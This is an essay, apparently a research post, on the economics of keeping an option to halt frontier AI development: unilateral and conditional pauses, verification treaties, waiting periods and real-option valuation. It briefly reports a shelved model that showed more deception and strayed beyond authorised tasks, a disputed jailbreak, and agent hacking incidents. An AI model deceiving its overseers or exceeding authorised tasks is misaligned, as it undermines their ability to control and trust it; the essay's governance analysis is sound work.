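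Under Plan C, the companies most concerned about safety build as large a lead as they can. Just before AI becomes dangerously powerful, they pause together and work on making it safe, then release it at the last moment before the others catch up. So Plan C also relies on a halt option, which a few companies hold jointly and plan to use very late. The option would be worth little if their lead had shrunk to a few weeks by then or if they failed to agree on when to stop. Alexander accepts that they might fail.

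Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that Plan C is the same as the openly nationalist case for racing, since in both the "good guys" accelerate to stay ahead of the bad ones. Tan's model supports part of this criticism. If every company that believes it is the most careful follows Plan C, they all speed up, including those that are mistaken. The criticism is weaker if the careful companies really are much safer and their rivals would race regardless.

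Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, offered a less stark choice. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, published on 3 November, Irving (2026) argued that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped training frontier models and perhaps also stopped smaller-scale capabilities research. It moves the staff to safety work and products instead of dismissing them. If the pause does not lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

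A company can preserve much of the option's value by resuming training if rivals don't join its halt. Suppose that rivals would cause 80% of the prevented catastrophes anyway, and that there is a one-in-four chance they would join a pause. If they join, the halt is worth 9, as in the original example. If they don't and the company stays halted anyway, the halt is worth −3. An unconditional halt is therefore worth 0.25 × 9 − 0.75 × 3 = 0 on average. If the company instead resumes training when nobody joins, it avoids that loss, and the halt is worth 2.25 on average, less the cost of the failed attempts. Each failed attempt would have to cost 40, twice as much as a complete halt, to cancel the gain.

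All this depends on the one-in-four chance, which is invented. If rivals are certain to ignore the pause, trying it has only downsides. If they are in a trust dilemma, they would pause if they believed others would too, and a visible pause that involves a large sacrifice could give them the evidence they need. But rivals in a prisoner's dilemma would take advantage of it.

Irving argues that it is no easier to get a company to promise to pause if others do than to get it to pause alone, because the promise obliges it to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, and companies seldom act on such evidence. A company that pauses alone can at least define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, but it would face much the same ambiguity later, when deciding whether enough rivals had followed.

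Mowshowitz thinks Alexander's strongest point is that a global pause is unlikely, so people must prepare for its failure. But he expects that reasonable calls for companies to stop would help even Plan C, and he sees the two efforts as largely complementary.

Alexander restated his position in a later reply, which Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. If both fail, he sees no reason to press the better side to surrender, just as he would not ask a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. Pace answers with an imaginary country that builds a nuclear arsenal large enough to kill everyone, in order to seize power before another country does. Pace implies that a government that had stopped one of the two countries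 would hardly reward the other. The analogies differ mainly in whether the careful company is defending itself against an existing threat or adding a new one.

Governments, too, could make a pause conditional. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious. It would then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing the race. Lifland thinks a domestic slowdown would not be enough, because making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead.

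Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Yet Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model until at least January, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Amodei calls the delay of at least six weeks very substantial in such a close race, and says that no incident prompted it. It is mainly meant to give Anthropic time to improve security and alignment. The length of the delay doesn't depend on what other companies do, so it may show how much a company loses by slowing down alone, but it gives rivals little reason to join.

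## The institutions that make a halt credible

In the worked example, a halt has a 50% chance of taking hold once someone orders it. For a real government, that probability, *q*, depends on which laws, inspectors and habits are already in place when a warning comes, and most of them take years to build.

### A chain of five links

A credible halt requires five things. Someone in a position to act has to notice a warning and take it seriously. Someone has to have the authority to order a halt, and the developers have to obey. Outsiders have to be able to check that they have obeyed, since a company or country that suspects its rivals of cheating will soon cheat too. And there has to be a rule for restarting, or governments may refuse to halt for fear that they could never start again.

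If each link holds with a probability of 0.9 and fails independently of the others, then

***q* = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59.**

So five institutions that each work nine times out of ten produce a halt that fails about two times in five.

A government must notice a warning before it orders a halt, so noticing strictly lies outside *q* as defined so far. But a government that ignores warnings wastes true and false ones alike, as a failed halt does, so the effect on the price is the same. The detection rate, *d*, already includes the chance that news of a danger reaches the government, so the first link should include only the chance that someone there then acts on it.

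A single weak link lowers *q* a lot. If four links each hold with probability 0.95 and the fifth with probability 0.5, *q* is 0.41. Making the four strong links perfect raises *q* only to 0.5, while improving the weak one to 0.95 raises it to 0.77.

In practice, the links don't fail independently. A president who dislikes regulation might ignore warnings, decline to order a halt and dismiss the inspectors. With each link at 0.9, *q* would be 0.9 if all five always failed together, and 0.5 if no two ever did. A common cause of failure therefore makes *q* higher than the product of the five probabilities, but it also means that repairing any one link raises *q* only a little.

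### A stop order in June 2026

A US government order to Anthropic on 12 June 2026 tested most of these links. It barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that the order was based on a disputed jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) and came three days after the models launched. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide and called the order disproportionate, according to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

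The government had found a legal power it could use within days, and the company objected but obeyed. But the halt had gaps. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including Cisco and the security firm Dragos, kept access to a preview version of Mythos, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access. The government's authority was also open to challenge, and it faced a lawsuit less than two weeks after the order (Hale, 2026, *'Way out of line'*).

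The restart went worst. In late June the government let more than 100 companies and institutions use Mythos 5 again but did not explain publicly how it chose them (Nordqvist, 2026, *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model*). It later lifted the restrictions on both models, ending a dispute of several weeks (CBS News, *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*).

This is decent evidence that Washington can stop an American company from selling a model, but much weaker evidence that it could stop one from being trained. Anyone with an account could see whether Anthropic had complied, but customers can't see whether a training run is still going.

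### The off switch and the brakes

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development on demand, which they call an *off switch*. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks the current course will probably end in catastrophe. They expect the world to need a halt, possibly for decades, but argue that even people who don't should want the switch, because the same ability to monitor and restrict AI would help against terrorism and threats to international stability.

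Much of the system for halting AI development is still undesigned. Barnett and Scher's open questions include which chips would need monitoring once a halt began, and what companies and governments should each do in an emergency.

They compare this plan with three alternatives: a US national project to build advanced AI first, light regulation, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as low only for their own plan. These ratings are their own judgements and cover the off switch and the halt that follows it together. The comparison therefore doesn't show what the switch would be worth to a society that never used it, which is a large part of its value as an option.

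Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, also supports building the ability to halt, but he starts from less pessimistic assumptions and gives more thought to how development would resume. He separates "red-lighting", which stops dangerous development, from "green-lighting", which approves further steps once they are safe enough. He thinks both could work within one country much as they do in aviation. A company would submit a *safety case*, a documented argument that its next step is safe, and could proceed only if a neutral regulator approved. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and an AI regulator could likewise approve or block development without controlling any powerful AI itself.

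The AI Futures Project doubts that safety cases are the right tool for now and would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid contested judgements about whether a model is safe. A cap requires fewer such judgements, so it may be easier to enforce, though it also restrains harmless research.

### A treaty between rivals

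Scher and colleagues describe how a halt could work between countries that don't trust each other. Under their draft agreement, the United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which other powerful countries could join later. A technical body would coordinate inspections, and each country could also use its own intelligence services to check on the others.

Authorities would first have to find existing chips, using sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity consumption, short-notice inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Inspectors would then need continuous physical access to the chips, at least until engineers develop tamper-resistant devices that can show whether a chip is running an existing model or training a new one. To enforce the agreement, countries would start with tools such as sanctions and visa bans, then disrupt the offending project if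 those failed.

The limits are strict enough that the Chinese company DeepSeek exceeded the proposed ceiling on training about fourfold with R1, a model published in January 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. They admit that their agreement would forgo useful AI, give up America's lead, risk leaks of secret information and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, though they think fewer than the present course does. They also accept that the political will doesn't exist yet, and they set out stages for governments to work towards the full agreement.

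Broad membership matters because a halt with few members would soon end. Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint halt by the two countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would last perhaps a couple of years.

A treaty that nobody can check may be worth very little. Carlsmith cites the Biological Weapons Convention, which lacked effective verification. The Soviet Union still ran a huge secret weapons programme at many sites for years. Secret research into better algorithms poses a similar problem, and Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to rule it out would be frightening in itself. He therefore expects a broad coalition could sustain a halt for a few years, but probably not for decades.

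Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks people give up on verification too quickly. In an interview with Robert Wiblin in July 2026, he recalled how the United States and the Soviet Union proved they were destroying bombers by sawing them in half on the runway and pulling the halves apart, so that the other side's spy planes could see. He suggests that the two sides in an AI agreement could similarly destroy equal amounts of computing capacity. That would reduce the known stock, though it wouldn't reveal how many chips either side had hidden.

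Approving a restart is harder still between rivals, because no neutral regulator has authority over them. Carlsmith expects that if the United States submitted a safety case to an international body with Chinese staff, American officials would assume that the algorithms in it would leak immediately. Any secret project could then use them, which would shorten the time that a halt could safely last. Governments could avoid this by sharing all their algorithms, but the leading country would lose much of its advantage.

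### What exists at the end of 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, less than a fifth of what a 200-megawatt data centre costs. Losing the European market would hurt it more, but it could still train a model in Texas and use it only in its own laboratories. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers even tests like those that led to the summer's break-ins, according to The Next Web's October article *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*.

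Evaluators inside AI companies help make a halt credible because they can raise an alarm, though somebody else has to stop the training. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving six people from METR access much like that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Evaluators depend on the companies for their access until a law requires it.

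Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes such a law. It would make embedded evaluators compulsory and let the government stop companies from releasing, training or internally using a dangerous model. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent officials from making "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", which is understandable after June. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power, despite "many huge problems", because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own gains.

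Companies have also stopped themselves. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) cites a report that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI noticed the problem, had the authority to act and did so without outside pressure. But it also wrote the standards and decided for itself when a successor, released in November, was ready.

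### Six weeks of delay, two or three days of time

Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks affected training itself, so it comes closer to a halt. But the AI Futures Project estimates that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of the delay's length. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small largely because the company's other research continued.

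The delay may still be a large commercial sacrifice, since rivals a few months behind can gain a lot in six weeks. But a large sacrifice by a company doesn't necessarily give society much time.

Anthropic's other measure is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model for research into making AI more capable. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days at first. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, and the AI Futures Project have estimated the effects if companies apply such waits throughout the period of rapid progress:

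| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (AI Futures Project) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (AI Futures Project) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 months | 126 days |
| 90 days | about 2 months | about 5 months | not estimated |

The AI Futures Project gives a single range for waits of 60 to 90 days, which the table splits between the last two rows. The two sets of estimates come from the same underlying model of AI progress, so they don't confirm each other even though they look consistent. The delays can exceed the waiting period because the wait applies to each successive model, but they are limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

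Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day promise far too weak. He compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe course is to stop the car.

Waiting 14 days gains very little time and is more valuable as practice for a halt. Anthropic will have to work out which teams must not use a new model, how to keep them from using it, and who decides when the wait is over. Having done this before should make a halt faster to carry out. Lifland also sees the wait as useful practice.

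### When to start again

Ord distinguishes a *pause*, after which development resumes by default, from a *moratorium*, which lasts until society decides to lift it. He prefers a moratorium on superintelligence because he thinks nobody has yet shown that creating it would be safe or legitimate.

The default matters most when people can't agree. In the worked example, the probability of danger after a warning is 40%. Restarting at that point would be worth

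0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 500 = −140,

so it would be a serious mistake to let a halt lapse just because a council was deadlocked. Restarting becomes worthwhile once the probability of danger falls below one in six, if we ignore any later chance to halt again.

A rule for restarting development can also be too strict. At a 10% probability of danger, restarting is worth 40. A government that required a probability of 1% would lose that gain if researchers could never get the risk that low. Carlsmith objects to requiring a formal proof of safety or a near-total consensus before lifting a halt, because the background risks continue in the meantime.

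Ord himself lists ways a moratorium could backfire. Besides creating an overhang of computing power, it might provoke a backlash or leave many developers just below the limit, ready to race as soon as it lifts. But it could also become easier to maintain as people get used to it and investors stop betting that it will end. Governments could avoid releasing every developer at once by lifting the halt in steps. Carlsmith wants something like this, a standing system that applies at each new level of capability, with standards that can change if unapproved projects are catching up.

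### How the ability to halt is lost

Even a good system decays. If each of the five links weakened by 2% a year, *q* would drop from 0.8 to 0.5 in less than five years, even if no one decided to give up the option.

*Expert staff leave.* In the 1980s the United States made Fogbank, a classified material used in some of its nuclear warheads. About two decades later it needed more to refurbish those warheads. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. Recovering the skill contributed to a year's delay and almost $70 million of extra cost. The agency had kept its legal powers and budget throughout, and it had plenty of time, which a government facing an AI emergency might not have.

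AI agencies are younger and more exposed to politics. The first director of the US AI Safety Institute left in February 2025, and that June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its mission. Governments can lose legal authority even faster. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report their largest training runs to the government, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

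Powers also weaken when nobody uses them. Officials have no precedents to follow, companies stop preparing for an order, and the first person to issue one looks extreme. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission was still planning to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, four months after it gained its new powers. That isn't slow for a regulator, but both companies had released new frontier models in the meantime.

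An agency may come to depend on systems that it might have to stop. The first exception to the June order restored access to Mythos 5, by Anthropic's account its strongest model for cybersecurity, for organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. There were good reasons for this, but the more governments rely on such models to fend off attacks, the harder it becomes to switch one off. ENISA's loss of access shows that a halt can also hurt agencies outside the country that orders it.

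Companies also revise their promises. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A November statement from the Center for AI Safety calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and criticizes it for that decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

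Nine months after withdrawing the promise, Anthropic delayed training anyway. That counts in its favour, but other companies and governments can't plan around a delay that may not come. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but in that passage he sets no test for reaching that conclusion and names no outsider to apply one. As with Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limits, a promise to stop is credible only if the company would still want to keep it when the time came.

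### Who should hold the right

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should police itself. He points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. If a company's owners would lose far more from a halt than society would, the company will tend to halt too late, however sincere its leaders are.

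Households might halt AI development too early. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a typical household that faces a 1% chance each year of a sudden leap in AI that raises total consumption by half. The household starts with 70% of all consumption. There is a 70% chance that the leap goes well for the household, in which case its share rises to 100% and its consumption more than doubles. If the leap goes badly, the household's share halves, its consumption falls by a quarter, and the owners of AI firms get the rest of total consumption. The household can't insure itself by buying shares in those firms, because founders and early investors hold them and some of the firms don't exist yet.

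In Chen's example, the household can veto AI development by permanently giving up 1% of its consumption, and it does. Total consumption would have risen either way, and the household's own consumption would have risen by more than 70% on average. But the household fears the bad outcome so much that it regards the gamble as equivalent to a certain loss of about 14%.

A loop of AI agents wrote most of the paper from an outline by Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board. Chen warns in the preface that the general result on vetoes is wrong as written and holds only without extinction risk. The example still holds when recalculated without that risk, but it depends on the household being extremely cautious. The curvature of the household's utility is 10, compared with 1 to 3 in most of the growth models. At 4, the value the paper uses to price AI stocks, the household would welcome development.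 It would want a veto, even a free one, only if the curvature were above about 5.

Insuring households is a better remedy than denying them a veto. Under the formula in Chen's paper, a tax of about 20% on what AI owners consume after a bad outcome would leave the household as well off as before, even if a tenth of the money were wasted. The household would then have no reason to use its veto. But it would have to trust the government to collect the tax from people who had just become far richer, so this remedy also needs strong institutions. A household that fears extinction rather than poverty would be right to ignore the offer.

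A government could hold the option on everyone's behalf and share the decision between two bodies, such as a regulator and a court. Suppose each independently approves 80% of the halts that society needs and 20% of those it doesn't. If both must agree, 64% of needed halts and 4% of needless ones go ahead. If either can act alone, the figures are 96% and 36%. With *q* at 0.5 for the rest of the chain, the option is worth about 9 when both must agree and about 12 when either can act, because at these stakes a missed danger does much more harm than a needless halt.

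This calculation leaves out deliberate abuse, which Carlsmith worries about most. He is fairly relaxed about domestic regulators, since governments already decide which drugs and aircraft may be sold, but much more worried about schemes that merge all advanced AI development into one project or rely on one country's military supremacy to restrain everyone else. Whoever controlled such a project could have both the power to halt development and the most powerful AI in the world. Independent oversight bodies, published decisions and time limits on these powers would reduce the danger.

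His other major worry is that restraint could let authoritarian countries overtake democracies, either because only the democracies slow down or because joint safety reviews expose their secrets. He thinks many people in AI safety dismiss this too easily. An off switch that works only on the most law-abiding developers would let authoritarian countries get ahead, which is a reason to build ways to check on rivals before relying on the ability to stop companies at home.

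### What a more reliable halt is worth

In the worked example, raising *q* from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the option's value from 9 to 14.4 before carrying costs. The improvement is worth up to 5.4 to society, or about a twentieth of the 100 that safe AI would bring. If all five links are equally strong, each link's probability of holding has to rise from 0.87 to 0.96, which means cutting its failures by two-thirds.

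The same improvement is worth 6.3 if failed halts cost as much as successful ones, because it reduces the number of failed attempts. It is worth 1.1 if the detection rate is 0.3, and 11.2 if detection is perfect.

The carrying cost includes the risk of abuse. Suppose the new powers brought a 1% chance of a tyranny as bad as the catastrophe, a loss of 500. The expected loss would be 5, which would use up nearly all of the 5.4 and leave 0.4 to pay for every inspector, laboratory and court. Safeguards that halved the chance of abuse would be worth 2.5.

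## Where the formal models stop applying

The valuations so far rest on assumptions that economists made for shares, factories and forests. Several of these assumptions are false for AI. Some conclusions hold without them, but often give only the direction of an effect or a break-even point.

### No market to set the price

A trader can price a put option without knowing how likely the share is to fall. Suppose a share costs $100 today and will be worth either $200 or $50 tomorrow, and a put lets its holder sell it tomorrow for $100. The put will pay nothing if the share rises and $50 if it falls. A trader can get the same result by borrowing a third of a share, selling it for $33.33 and adding $33.33 of her own. If the share rises, buying back the third takes all $66.67. If it falls, buying it back costs $16.67 and she keeps $50. The put must therefore cost $33.33 too, however likely the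 share is to fall, or someone could make a riskless profit.

Nobody can do this for a halt, because no traded asset tracks the value of AI to society. Shares in AI companies track their owners' profits, which can rise while everyone else's prospects get worse, and no hedge pays out after extinction. The 32.6 in the continuous-time example is therefore the value to a planner who is indifferent to risk and believes that volatility is 30%, not a market price.

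Alexander and Chen (2018), in *Model Risk in Real Option Valuation*, study options whose holders can't hedge. The value of such an option depends on the decision-maker's beliefs and attitude to risk. They define this value as the certain sum she would find as satisfying as the risky opportunity. She can use these values to rank her opportunities, but she can't enter them in a set of accounts.

The value of a halt can depend heavily on the planner's attitude to risk. Suppose the gain of 100 and the loss of 500 in the worked example are sums of money. A planner who is indifferent to risk values a perfect halt at 50. If a planner instead starts with 1,000 and gets the same satisfaction from every doubling of her wealth, proceeding with a perfect halt is as good to her as having 1,090 for certain. Proceeding irrevocably is as good as having 1,017, so the halt is worth about 73. If she starts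 with only 510, a catastrophe would leave her with 10, so she would refuse to proceed without a halt, and having one is worth about 89.

Some familiar rules are also unreliable. Alexander and Chen find that a real option can lose value as volatility rises and gain value as the cost of investing rises. So greater uncertainty about AI doesn't necessarily make the ability to halt more valuable, although it did in the continuous-time model. They also point out that a company whose board meets once a month probably gets less from an option than a company that can act at any moment. An international council that had to assemble before ordering a halt would have the same problem.

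Alexander and Chen cite a 2011 proof by Grasselli that the freedom to choose when to invest is still worth something to a risk-averse person who can't hedge any of the risks.

### Losses without a limit

The worked example counts a catastrophe as a loss of 500, but many people would put no limit on the loss from extinction. Without a limit, extremely unlikely disasters can dominate the calculation.

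Suppose that a loss of 100 has a 10% chance, and that each loss ten times larger is a fifth as likely. A loss of 1,000 then has a 2% chance and a loss of 10,000 has a 0.4% chance. These three add 10, 20 and 40 to the expected loss, and the next would add 80, so the total depends on the largest loss the modeller includes. If each tenfold larger loss were a twentieth as likely, the additions would be 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total would never exceed 20. Statisticians call a distribution *fat-tailed* when the probability of extreme events shrinks slowly.

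Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that fat tails are hard to avoid when people know little about a danger. In a leading case of his model, a bell curve describes how much consumption will grow or shrink, but people have to estimate the curve's width from a limited number of observations. Averaging over the possible widths gives a curve that looks almost the same in the middle but has much fatter tails.

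In a disaster, people are poor, so a little extra consumption is worth a great deal to them. In Weitzman's model, this value grows exponentially as disasters get worse, while their probability shrinks much more slowly. The expected value of a little extra consumption in the future is therefore infinite, and no finite number of observations changes that. Weitzman calls this the *dismal theorem*.

Weitzman gets a finite answer by setting a floor on consumption, which he derives from how much people would pay to avoid the end of civilisation. If they value survival at 100 times a year's consumption, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption. If they value it at 1,000 times, the floor is 0.1%, and a little extra consumption there is worth about a hundred times as much as at the 1% floor. Weitzman admits that nobody has a good way to choose between such figures, though the choice can decide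 the result.

The theorem matters most for dangers about which we have little theory or experience. It matters less for asteroids, because astronomers know roughly how often large ones hit the Earth. Weitzman includes "runaway computer systems" in a short list of possible catastrophes comparable to climate change, though his intuition in 2009 was that climate change was more critical. Superintelligence fits his conditions at least as well as the climate does, since nobody has observed it.

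The main reply is Nordhaus's *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), which shows that the result requires more than a fat tail. Either the tail must be very fat or people must be extremely averse to risk, and in both cases their dread of losing everything must have no limit. Someone with such dread would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were one in 10^1,000,000. Real societies tolerate tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

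Nordhaus also looked at how output per person changed in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls of more than half were surprisingly common, at about 1% of his observations, but the tail wasn't fat enough for the dismal theorem to apply unless people are more risk-averse than economists usually find. This result is somewhat reassuring about wars and collapsing commodity prices, but it is weak evidence about AI because no country in the data lost its entire population.

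His other objection is that the theorem leaves out policy. If the worst outcomes would happen whatever society does, they can't affect what it should do. Likewise, catastrophes that rivals would cause anyway add nothing to the value of a halt, however terrible they are.

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, finds this objection less convincing than the one about unlimited dread. When nobody can be sure how much safety a sacrifice will bring, the infinities can return even in a model that includes policies. Limiting dread removes them, but someone then has to decide how bad a catastrophe is, which is an ethical question. Asking the public may not settle it. Millner shows that adding up people's preferences can make society's dread unlimited even if every individual's dread is limited, because a tiny minority of very risk-averse people can dominate the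 total.

It might seem that an infinite loss would make the ability to halt infinitely valuable. It doesn't, as long as the planner can also refuse to go ahead. This table varies the loss in the worked example and leaves everything else alone, including the 10% probability of danger:

| Loss in a catastrophe | Proceeding irrevocably | Proceeding with the imperfect halt | Value of the imperfect halt |
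|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 500 | 40 | 49 | 9 |
| 900 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| 1,000 | −10 | 14 | 14 |
| 1,200 | −30 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | −410 | −266 | 0 |

Below 200, the planner would ignore the warnings. Above 1,200, she should stop at once, because a halt that fails half the time gives too little protection. Between 200 and 1,200, the option is worth something, but at most 21.

Nordhaus suggests a test for whether the tail matters, using the example of building rules near an earthquake fault. The planner works out the best rule for a once-a-century earthquake, then for rarer and larger ones, and checks whether the rule keeps changing. In the table, the decision stops changing at 1,200, so a planner who is sure extinction would be worse than that doesn't need to know how much worse.

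But many governments may be politically unable to stop before a warning arrives. For them, refusing isn't an option, so the last row should compare −266 with −410. The imperfect halt is then worth 144, and its value does grow without limit as the loss grows.

### Prices without probabilities

There are no past cases of superintelligence from which to estimate the probability of danger, so the 10% figure is as open to dispute as the loss. A planner who doesn't trust any single figure can instead work out which probabilities would make the ability to halt worth maintaining.

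Suppose that cost is 5, and the loss is 500 again. The reliable halt in this table catches every danger and always takes hold, but still has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 and a cost of halting of 20:

| Type of halt | Worth a carrying cost of 5 if the probability of danger is | Highest value before carrying cost |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect | 7% to 20% | 19 |
| Reliable | 3% to 77% | 70 |
| Perfect | 1% to 95% | 83 |

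People who disagree widely about the danger can still agree that a reliable way to halt development is worth building, but an imperfect one appeals only to people with a narrow range of views. Those who put the danger below 7% think it would avert too little harm to be worth building, and those who put the danger above 20% would rather stop now than depend on an imperfect halt. Making the halt more reliable may therefore do more to win agreement than arguing about the probability.

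These limits depend on the loss. If the loss were 1,000, the range for the imperfect halt would be 4% to 11%. People can use a break-even value to see what they would have to believe, but they still have to decide whether they do.

A range of values can mislead if it covers only the extreme cases. The imperfect halt is worth 1.5 before carrying costs at a probability of 5% and 4 at 20%, but its value peaks at 19 between those probabilities.

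### When both choices are hard to undo

Climate economists found that irreversible harm doesn't always call for more caution, although Arrow and Fisher's result is often taken to mean that it does. The reason is that cutting emissions can be irreversible too. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, but a power company that replaces its coal plants can't get its money back if the danger turns out to be small.

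Saphores and Carr's *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect* summarises how earlier economists disagreed about this. Robert Pindyck modelled uncertainty about how much the damage will cost society and found that greater uncertainty is a reason to delay investing in cleaner technology. Charles Kolstad, and separately Alistair and David Ulph, found that the case for extra caution depends on technical assumptions about people's preferences and how they learn.

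In Saphores and Carr's own model, a pollutant builds up and slowly decays. A planner can make a single, unrecoverable payment to cut emissions. The amount of pollution also fluctuates randomly, and she observes it whether or not she has paid. When this randomness is small, the unrecoverable cost favors waiting, the lasting pollution favors acting early, and no simple rule holds. When the randomness is large enough, she should cut emissions at once.

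Large swings in pollution favour action because damage rises faster than pollution. If pollution is equally likely to double or disappear, and damage depends on its square, the average damage is twice what it would be if pollution stayed the same. In one version of the model, with an interest rate of 5% and 1% of the pollutant decaying each year, the benefit of a given cut doubles as volatility rises from zero to about 19%, and grows without limit as volatility approaches 26%.

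The prospect of learning more about AI isn't enough to determine whether we should slow down. A planner has to compare the chance that continuing will do lasting harm with the chance that halting will.

Suppose she will learn for certain within a year whether development is dangerous. If she continues in the meantime, there is a chance *x* that she passes the point of no return before she finds out. If she halts for the year, there is a chance *h* that development never restarts. Ignoring the cost of a year's delay and of the halt itself, halting is better if

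***pxL* > *h*(1 − *p*)*B*.**

The left side is the expected harm from continuing for the year, and the right side is the expected benefit lost to a halt that becomes permanent. With *p* at 10%, *L* at 500 and *B* at 100, halting is better only if *x* is more than 1.8 times *h*. If a warning raises *p* to 40%, *x* needs to be only more than 0.3 times *h*.

### Whether a pause would last forever

The argument that *h* is large has become more prominent. On 30 November 2026, wolajacy argued that AI progress comes only from falling computing costs, which work slowly, and growing investment, which works fast but depends on momentum and market sentiment. A pause would destroy that momentum and leave only falling computing costs to drive progress. On this view, never building superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate risk of extinction, because everyone alive would eventually die without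 it.

The best reply appeared three weeks earlier, in Katja Grace's *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). She thinks there is little risk that a halt would last extremely long, because people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares the worry to that of someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case she can never get warm again.

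Grace is more convincing about *forever*. Even on wolajacy's account, computing would keep getting cheaper. If its cost halved every two years, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost about $10 million in twenty years, and many organisations could pay for it without an investment boom. Lost skills would slow them down, but the makers of Fogbank eventually recovered theirs.

A twenty-year delay would still be a severe loss for people who would die in the meantime, so wolajacy's argument remains largely persuasive for someone who counts only people now alive. The delay is a much smaller part of what is at stake if later generations count too.

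Grace also questions why people today should decide for people later. A halt might last because nobody *can* restart development, or because a better-informed society keeps deciding not to. Only the first removes options. In the second case, society is using the option as intended, even if some people today would dislike the result.

But suppose wolajacy is right that a halt has a 50% chance of being permanent. At a 10% probability of danger, halting for a year is worthwhile only if continuing has more than a 90% chance of passing the point of no return. If a warning raises the probability of danger to 40%, that chance only needs to be 15%. The risk of a permanent halt is therefore a strong reason not to halt on weak evidence, but a much weaker one after a serious warning.

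### Waiting to regulate

Opponents of early regulation use option arguments too. Writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Rinehart argues in *The Value of Waiting* (2025) that regulators hold a real option, because they can pass a rule now or keep their authority in reserve until they see where the problems are. If they pass a rule too soon, they lose the value of waiting and risk getting the rule wrong.

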